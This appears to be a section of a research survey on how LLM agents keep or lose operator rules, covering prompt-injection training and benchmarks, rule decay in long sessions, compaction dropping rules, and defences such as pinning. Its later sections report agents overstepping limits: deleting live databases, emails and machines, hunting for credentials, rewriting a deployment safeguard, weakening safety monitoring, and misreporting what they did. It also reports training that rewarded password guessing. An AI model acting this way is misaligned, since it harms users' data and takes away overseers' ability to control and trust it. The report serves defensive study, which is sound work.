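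During training, another model fills in the blank with a message, gets feedback on whether the current version of the trained model complied with it, and revises the message until no attempts remain. The attacks therefore become harder as the trained model improves. To discourage over-refusal, some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. A model trained without these tasks averaged 83.1% on tests for over-refusal, compared with 95.0% for a model trained on the full set, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

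OpenAI applied the full training to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Developer and user conflicts, correct | 83% | 95% |
| System and developer conflicts, correct | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's prompt injection tests, resisted | 44% | 100% |
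| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Win rate against an older model, o1, in chat | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training tasks were artificial, but practice at protecting PINs and including particular words made the model better at following safety policies and ignoring instructions in tool results. Its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its chat quality fell slightly.

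The perfect score on OpenAI's prompt injection tests shows only that the model resisted a fixed list of attacks. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks, letting them revise their attempts and offering bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. They made about 52 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, and only 0.4% of individual attempts succeeded. For a shop whose customers can file any number of tickets, the 11.7% is more relevant than the 0.4%. The task success rate fell to 7.1% when GPT-5-Mini-R also checked its own responses for violations. The researchers also trained a model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, and its success rate rose gradually during training.

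### Newer models on IH-Benchmark

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. The benchmark, which first appeared in July 2026, has 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In the others, a tool result contains an instruction that the user did not give. Some of the tool conflicts take place in simulated workplaces for coding, retail and health support, where the model chooses which tools to call and its actions have lasting effects. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

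| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

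The best models perform much better than those of 2025, though the tests differ. Performance also varies widely between models. Grok 4.20 almost matched Claude Opus 4.6 when users challenged the system message, but it followed injected instructions in more than a third of the tool conflicts. An operator who had tested only whether Grok obeyed the system message would have missed this.

Results also varied with the kind of instruction. On average, models resisted 80.3% of injected instructions to disclose information but only 49.8% of those that changed the format of the answer, such as by switching its language. A wrong format usually does less harm than a leak, but it still means a stranger's text controlled the output. Models obeyed system rules banning one named tool 89.5% of the time, but obeyed those banning all tools only 53.2% of the time.

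McCauley and colleagues also tested whether a warning in the system prompt helped models resist instructions in tool results. A detailed warning raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both scored about 31% without the warning, but adding it raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova to only 35.2%. As with the privacy policies tested in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, the effect of stricter wording depended heavily on the model.

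A model could in theory score well by refusing to do anything, but this was uncommon. In a sample of 10,000 tool conflicts that models had passed, a grading model rated the user's task as fully completed in 79.0% of cases and mostly completed in another 16.8%. But the conflicts were fixed in advance and mostly involved actions that would otherwise be harmless. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score means that none of 1,824 prepared scenarios worked, which gives little idea of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

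The benchmark also assumes that tool results have no authority of their own, which is not true of every system. McCauley and colleagues describe an operator who tells an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's answer is a tool result, but it carries the operator's authority. Similarly, a document can carry a user's authority if the user asks the agent to follow it. A document that is merely labeled as coming from a permission checker has no such authority.

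### Three stages of a failure

A benchmark score shows how often a model broke the ranking but not why. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into three stages and look for the first one that failed. Suppose the shop's agent has read the forged notice from the finance department and refunded $160. The agent's written reasoning might show any of these failures:

- **Identification.** The reasoning never mentions the $100 cap, or it misstates the cap.
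- **Resolution.** The reasoning mentions both the cap and the notice but concludes that the notice takes priority.
- **Realisation.** The reasoning concludes that the cap applies, and the agent requests a $160 refund anyway.

Kariyappa and Suh studied how these failures change with the length of a conversation. They adapted conflicts from *IHEval* by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user's conflicting request. At each length, they tested three models on 541 conflicts about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. A grading model then read the reasoning behind each failure and assigned the failure to a stage.

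Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially on the formatting rules, and the cause often changed. With no added exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution, ranking the rule wrongly, but as the conversation grew it increasingly failed to identify the rule at all. Gemma 4 31B also shifted towards identification failures, although it had relatively few failures overall.

The pattern was different in the safety conflicts, where Gemma followed the system message almost every time, regardless of conversation length. Qwen failed more often, mainly at resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as conversations grew, mostly at realisation. In one example, the system message contained an access code that the response must not include, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model's reasoning included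 the rule against revealing the access code, but the pseudocode it wrote contained the code.

A further experiment suggests that a model can recognise a conflict between two instructions and still fail to follow the higher-ranked one. The system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one added exchange and in none after eight. When the researchers instead asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it recognised the conflict almost every time, even in the longest conversations.

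Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build a monitor, in which the same model checks each new message for conflicts and adds a warning if it finds one. The monitor reduced failures, but some adaptive attacks still succeeded. In almost all of those, the monitor had detected the conflict.

The diagnosis relies on written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its output. Still, failures at different stages need different remedies. Repeating the $100 rule later in the context might help an agent that has lost track of it, but would do little for one that states the rule correctly and then breaks it.

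*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three stages to artificial tasks in which the system message and the user message each tell the model to transform the other's text. The table gives the share of failures at each stage for six of the nine models analysed. Some rows add up to less than 100% because the table leaves out replies that fully carried out the user's instruction and because a few requests failed for technical reasons.

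| Model | Identification | Resolution | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.9% | 6.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 12.4% | 80.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.7% | 0.0% | 89.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K3 Max | 4.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

The high realisation figures show that these models seldom chose the wrong task in the replies counted here, but they don't show that agents usually ignore their own decisions. A response counted as correct only if every character was right, so a model that chose the correct task but made a small error would appear in the last column.

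### Position, role and label

A system prompt differs from other text in several ways at once. It comes first, it has the system role, and it usually reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these could be part of the explanation. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated them by keeping the wording of each instruction the same and changing how it reached the model. They used five placements:

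- an operator's policy in the system message
- a code repository's configuration, also in the system message but under its own label
- a message from the user
- a tool result
- a saved note from an earlier session, labelled as such and sent as a user message

The instructions in each scenario were incompatible, so a program could tell which one the model had followed. In one scenario, the instruction in each of the five placements required a different style of capitals and punctuation for the same field names. Other scenarios concerned which tool to call first, where to save a file, what order to follow for three steps, or whether to refuse a restricted action.

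The researchers tested 14 open-weight models: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They ran each Qwen model with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 setups and almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models usually followed the first, doing so in 72% to 95% of replies. That fell to between 23% and 63% when the same instructions were in separate messages. The models also followed the first more often when both were in the system message, where they followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time.

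An example prompt in OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, written for a model that checks responses, states that the later of two instructions with equal authority replaces the earlier one. Yet the two gpt-oss models followed the later of two conflicting lines in their developer message, which takes the place of the system message, only 29% and 33% of the time. If an operator corrects an old rule by adding a new one at the end of the system prompt, the agent might therefore still follow the old rule, so deleting it would be safer.

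The model families differed more when the conflict was between messages.

| Family | Followed an operator's line sent first over a later message | Followed the later of two messages from other sources | Effect of the system role in tool and file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% | 69% to 89% | 6 to 49 points lower |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% | 60% to 81% | 9 to 30 points lower |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% | 51% and 58% | 11 and 14 points lower |

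When messages conflicted, the Qwen models usually followed the later one rather than a policy at the start of the context. The gpt-oss models favoured the operator, which fits their training on the instruction hierarchy, although they also differ from Qwen in other ways.

The last column compares two ways of delivering the operator's policy at the start of the context. One used the system message, or the developer message for gpt-oss. The other put the same text in an ordinary user message, labeled as the operator's policy. When the agent had to act, by calling a tool or saving a file, all 26 setups followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the labeled user message. The hierarchy is supposed to have the opposite effect.

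The system role may not be the whole cause. These models' chat formats put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy there sits beside them, while a policy in a user message comes after them. In tasks about output format, which offered no such tools, the drop did not occur in any setup, and the developer role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues could not separate the effect of the role from the effect of being near the tool descriptions.

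The success of the labelled text fits the earlier evidence from role probes that models partly infer a speaker's role from how text reads. But labels can also be misused, because a customer can write one in a ticket as easily as an operator can in a prompt.

Sending the policy after the competing message instead of before it raised the policy's success by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. But an attacker's text in a recent tool result has the same advantage of coming later. At most 3% of replies in any setup mentioned a conflict or hedged about it, so an operator reading the agent's output would seldom learn that the agent had dropped an instruction.

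It is unclear how far these results extend to the most capable models. Laddha and colleagues tested no closed-weight models, and most of their instructions were a single line. Early policies were weak on Qwen, but not on every model. GPT 5.4 followed the system message in 98.3% of conflicts on *IH-Benchmark*, where the user's request also came later. That benchmark did not vary order within a message or compare the system role with a labelled user message, so it is unknown whether frontier models share those two weaknesses. The closest evidence comes from the two gpt-oss models, which had hierarchy training and still showed both weaknesses.

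### Training on conflicting goals

The most recent attempt to strengthen the ranking, from October 2026, changes the kind of conflict that models train on. Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarise this ticket" is a goal, and "in three bullet points" is a constraint. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

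An injected instruction often does that, by giving the agent a different job. To fill the gap, the researchers had one model, GLM-5.2, write instructions for transforming text, each with a program that produces the correct result, and had another, GPT-5.6 Sol, check them. They kept 99 instructions and paired each with every other in both orders, which gave 9,702 conflicts (99 × 98), of which 9,544 were usable. In one pair, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user tells it to swap capitals and lowercase in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out.

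The researchers trained two small models to prefer the correct response to the one that obeyed the user. They measured the effect on four other benchmarks with a ratio:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict ÷ score without one

A model that scores 80% on a task normally and 60% when another instruction conflicts with it has a conflict resistance of 75%. The training raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the new conflicts to part of NVIDIA's training set also beat using that part alone by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison.

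In one test case, a user asked Qwen3.5-9B to analyse a code repository, and a file in the repository contained an instruction for readers to run an installation command. Before training, the model tried to run the command. After training, it summarised the repository and asked the user before installing anything.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked message as the data it works on. This is in effect the separation of instructions and data that designs such as ASIDE are meant to build into a model. The training may also teach this separation too broadly. In a small fraction of cases, conflict resistance rose above 100%, meaning the model did its task better with a conflicting instruction than without one. The researchers treat this as a sign of over-defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.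 They did not test attacks adapted to the trained models, so it is unknown whether the gains would last against a persistent attacker.

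## How limits weaken as a session grows

An agent can break a limit even when nothing it reads contradicts that limit. As the shop's agent works through the day's tickets, the growing text can weaken the $100 rule's effect on the model, and compaction can delete the rule. Because the rule limits a daily total, the model also has to keep a running count, which it can get wrong even while the rule is still in its context.

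### Rules that compete with later text

Kariyappa and Suh saw Gemma 4 31B drop an English-only rule as harmless exchanges accumulated, but a user had asked it to answer in French. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well a model follows a rule when nobody asks it to break it.

Gamage put 12 models through a scripted debugging session with simulated tools. Early on, the model read a file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every reply and five forbidding something. The user then told the model to continue for a varying number of turns before asking for a detailed report on the incident. A program checked that report against the rules. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed seven of the rules, with 30 sessions at each length.

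| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a session grows but keep following requirements, and warns that most security rules are prohibitions. The table supports a narrower claim, because two of the five prohibitions account for most of the decline in compliance. Incident reports often include lists and code extracts, so compliance with a prohibition may decline mainly when the task encourages what it forbids. Models did not always follow requirements either, as Qwen 3.5 left out the audit tag in more than half of its reports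 at every session length.

One possible reason for the difference is that a model that follows a requirement can later copy the example in its own earlier replies. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, and a single lapse adds a bad one. Gamage could not separate this effect from that of distance. Gemma 4 31B, the model that stopped following its English-only rule, broke a formatting rule only twice in 363 sessions, so session length alone is a poor guide to whether a rule will hold.

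Adding tools can weaken compliance, as a longer conversation can. When Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 extra tokens, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%, and Qwen's fell from 60% to 10%. On two other models, Gamage compared these descriptions with neutral ones of similar length. Length alone explained 38% of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it on Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text also matters.

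### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers often put standing rules in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Common advice is to keep the file short and place important rules carefully. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) tested such advice in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) The agent never added the comment in sessions without the file, so the comment's presence showed that the agent was following the rule.

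McMillan varied four features of the files and ran 50 sessions for each combination tested. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 working on one codebase.

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
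| Number of files | One, two, or two plus files for particular folders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For file length and contradictory rules, a further analysis favoured no effect. For position and the number of files, the study ruled out only effects larger than about six percentage points. The longer files surrounded the rule with more project guidance, so the file-length result is also some evidence that agents don't follow a rule less often just because others accompany it. But even 500 lines is short compared with what an agent reads in a long session.

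The agent did become less likely to follow the rule as it wrote more code. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that starts at 70% has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Fifteen functions later, the odds would be

2.33 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 0.98

which is a compliance rate of about 50%.

The real decline was less regular. In half of the sessions with a lapse, the first lapse came by about the fourth function. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, its compliance in one type of file fell from 98% over the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. When it added a login system, its compliance showed no overall downward trend. McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs replication. It did also appear on a second codebase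 and with Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of task affected compliance more than any feature of the files did. Compliance was 71.3% on the dashboard and 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar.

### Instructions spread over several messages

In an earlier experiment, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a large drop in performance in conversations that were not especially long. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, they split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One puzzle asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when the boy will be ready, then supplies the other facts over several messages.

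In multi-turn conversations, performance on six kinds of task fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, with a drop even at two turns. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their early answers. This can lead an agent to break a rule it hasn't forgotten. If the shop's agent decides too early that a customer qualifies for a refund, it may stick to that decision even after a later message shows otherwise.

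Newer models still show the effect. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. But *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that search for documents, reports that at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The cause is disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, rather than to a loss of ability.

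### Rules lost in compaction

A model may still follow a rule whose influence has weakened, because the rule is still in its context. Compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, can remove the rule completely. A model usually writes that summary and has to predict what will matter later, so it may leave out a rule that seems outdated because it hasn't yet applied to anything in the session.

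In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported a failure of this kind. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent afterwards saved her rule in a memory file that survives compaction.

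Yue published screenshots of the exchange, but the explanation is her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as such. Losing the first instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation to see whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and Yue's rule, and compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens. They did this 20 times and continued from each summary in five ways, using neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

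The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Losing the rule therefore made deletion much more likely. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 summaries.

The same researchers inserted 15 other rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. In histories of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% survived. Part of the reason is that summaries grow much more slowly than the session. One model's summaries averaged 672 tokens for the shorter histories and 857 for the longer ones. But many of the long histories were separate conversations joined together, so a summariser could reasonably have dropped an early rule as out of date. Among 126 rules that occurred naturally in programming tasks, the best method kept 28.6%.

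In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a longer context. Chen gave seven models a rule, some unrelated work and then a request that the rule forbade, such as a purchase above $100. With the rule visible, no model broke it. After compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. In follow-up tests on one model, GLM-5.1, a long context without compaction caused no violations. When the summary omitted the rule, the violation rate was 60%, and restoring the rule to that summary brought the rate back to zero.

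The quality of the summary also mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who uses a cheaper model to write summaries could make a reliable agent break its limits more often. But Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, and violations became less common as the word limit for summaries rose.

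In a long session, a rule can be lost at any of many summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied more capable models on programming tasks that ran for hours. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist.

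The agents could lose rules without getting worse at their tasks. For Opus and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed with how often the harness compacted the context. The agents could reread their code from disk, but the rules existed only in the context. An operator who monitors only whether tasks get done would miss the loss. However, the researchers could not attribute the cheating they saw to compaction, because the cheating began before the harness first compacted the context.

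Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in Wang and colleagues' artificial histories. But it lost 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. An instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" is therefore more likely to be lost than a request for a new button.

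Putting a rule in the system prompt can protect it, because many harnesses keep the system prompt and compact only what follows. When Chen put rules in a system message that survived compaction, violations did not increase. They rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user, 45 points from saved memory and 33 points from a tool. In a harness that keeps the system prompt, the shop's $100 rule would survive, but a staff member's request at noon to hold all refunds on gift cards might not.

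### Repeating, moving and pinning a rule

The simplest remedy is to state the rule again. When Wang and colleagues repeated Yue's rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. But in all 13, the agent had just read the rule. In one, it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

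Repeating a rule before compaction also made it more likely to survive, but most of the benefit came from the first 10 repetitions, and it levelled off at about 30. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns, at an interval chosen for each model, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this.

Moving a rule closer to the end of the context helps it survive compaction, probably because the request for a summary comes directly after it. In histories of 100,000 tokens, one summariser kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. The advantage is hard to maintain because the next tool result leaves the rule further from the end. McMillan found no reliable effect from moving a rule within an instruction file, and of the five positions, the bottom had the lowest compliance. Models also tend to follow the earlier of two conflicting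 lines in the same message.

A more dependable method is pinning, in which the harness stores the rule separately and adds it back, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16 pinned together. Chen also tested whether pinning made three of the models refuse legitimate requests. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

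An operator can mark in advance which rules to pin, but users add others as they go. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summariser to look out for rules worked less well. It kept under 40% of them in the hardest set of conversations.

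The list missed almost 12% of rules about which actions the agent may take, the most important kind for the shop. It covers only what users write, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. The researchers describe how to add rules and skip duplicates, but not how to remove a rule that the user has withdrawn. Chen notes that pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, so it can't cover expectations that nobody wrote down.

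Saving the full history to a file avoids having to choose what to keep. Salle and colleagues tried this to preserve task performance, but it did no better than an ordinary summary. It is also poorly suited to recovering lost rules, because an agent that no longer has a rule in its context has little reason to search for it.

A pinned rule is still an instructed limit, so the model can read it and break it. Kariyappa and Suh therefore also tested two monitors that have the model review its draft against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrite it if necessary. The better monitor on each model cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99%, but the review adds a step to every response.

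### Running totals and parallel sessions

None of these remedies gives the agent the running total it needs to apply a daily limit. Suppose a customer of the shop reports a late delivery in the morning, a missing lid at noon and a scratched pan in the afternoon, and the agent refunds $40, $35 and $30. Each refund is under $100, but together they come to $105.

If T is the total already refunded to the customer that day and r is the next refund, the rule allows the refund only if

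T + r ≤ 100

For the three refunds, T is $0, $40 and $75. The third fails the test because 75 + 30 = 105, which is over 100. The rule is in the system prompt, but T isn't written anywhere. To calculate it, the model has to find the customer's earlier refunds among everyone else's tickets, leave out yesterday's and add up the rest. If it checks only whether r is below 100, it will approve all three.

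Compaction makes a limit harder to keep even when the rule survives. A summary might record that the agent resolved 85 tickets but not how much each customer received. The agent would then have the $100 rule but no record of earlier payments, so it couldn't tell a customer who had already been paid from one who had received nothing.

These studies offer only indirect evidence on how often agents lose count. Chen's $100 limit applied to each purchase separately, so no model had to keep a running total. The split snowball puzzle comes closer to testing this, since its answer depends on numbers from different messages. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment with an agent built on GPT-5 that compacted its context. The agent scored 70.5 on a test of web research but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input. A refund total depends on fewer lines, but missing one can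 change the decision.

Parallel sessions can break the limit even if the model never makes a mistake. Suppose one session handles the $40 and $30 refunds while another handles the $35 refund. The first session's total is $70 and the second's is $35, so each stays within the limit. The customer has received $105, but neither context includes that total. A longer memory or a better summary would not help, because each session has a separate history.

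The agent could look up the customer's refunds before each payment, which would catch most cases. But if two sessions check at the same moment, both might find a total of $40. One approves $35, expecting a total of $75, and the other approves $30, expecting $70. Both payments go through, bringing the total to $105 again. To prevent this, a single counter has to check the total and record the new refund in one step, before any other request can use the old figure. That counter has to be in code that every session shares, such as the refund service.

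## Cases the written limits did not foresee

With a running total, the shop's agent would know how much it has already refunded, but not whether the $100 rule covers returning a duplicate payment. Written rules leave such gaps because whoever writes them can foresee only some cases. The gaps appear when the agent's environment contradicts an assumption behind the rule, when the task conflicts with the limit, and when a user gives authority to a document that someone else wrote.

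### Rules that assume the wrong surroundings

Software companies usually keep a test copy of their system, called staging, separate from production, the live version that customers use. Suppose the shop tells its agent to delete old test orders and to work only in staging. But someone has put the wrong login in the agent's settings, and that login gives access to the production database.

"Staging only" is an instruction, but it also describes where the agent is, and that description is now false. The agent may never notice. If it does, perhaps because the database has "prod" in its name, it has an instruction that rules out the database and a login that gives access to it. It could stop and ask, or it could take the login as a sign that the operator meant this database after all. Stopping is clearly better, since losing live orders is worse than a delay, but the instruction doesn't cover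 this choice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it cleaned up three others without asking, stopping running programs and removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. The user had assumed that the named machines would be there.

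Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of this situation. Researchers gave the model tasks on a simulated desktop computer and made the intended solution impossible, for instance by asking it to forward an email that didn't exist. The right response is to report the problem, but an overeager agent might write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 used such workarounds slightly more often than two earlier Claude models, whether the system prompt encouraged or discouraged them. Discouraging them still reduced them.

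An agent can cause damage by accident even when it hasn't misread a rule. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases where it ran with full access and no sandbox. While trying to change a variable that pointed to a temporary folder, it wiped the user's home folder. Clearer instructions would not have prevented this, because the agent wasn't trying to delete those files.

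In the best-known accident, an agent had a clear instruction but made a wrong assumption about its environment. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to change nothing without permission. Fortune reported that month that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable.

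Lemkin's instruction was hard to misinterpret, so this was partly disobedience. But Replit's product also gave an agent doing development work access to live data, with no safeguard except the instruction. An agent without a production login can't make this mistake, however it interprets its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases.

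### Persistence read as permission

Agents are useful partly because they try another way when something fails, but the same habit can take them past a limit that nobody spelled out. Suppose a shop's agent has been told not to change settings, and a staff member asks it to get the checkout page working again. The agent finds in the logs that a program has frozen. Restarting the program would fix the page, and the rule doesn't mention restarts, so an agent inclined to finish its task will probably decide that a restart is allowed.

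OpenAI traces misbehaviour in coding work mainly to eagerness to finish and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job couldn't read its files. The user had said nothing about credentials, and the agent searched hidden folders for saved ones, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job.

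A user's request can conflict with a limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a user wanted emergency changes deployed directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code. GPT-6 Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception and then tried to use it. The user had asked for a deployment that the safeguard forbade, but had not asked the agent to change the safeguard. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

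Training can teach this habit by accident. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, some of the company's computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no credentials. Rewarding completion of these tasks encouraged the model to guess common passwords or, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself.

Anthropic then tested its models on other login-screen tasks that had not shown this problem in training. All its production models tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. An audit found that around half of the company's computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such hacks. Anthropic removed those environments from future training until it could improve them.

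### How often agents overreach

OpenAI estimated the rate of unauthorised actions by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. A newer model redid the final turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then read the newer model's reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval.

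GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, and Astra received 34. In an earlier simulation, Sol had reached level 3 more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspected this was partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and noted that system prompts urging persistence could make the problem worse.

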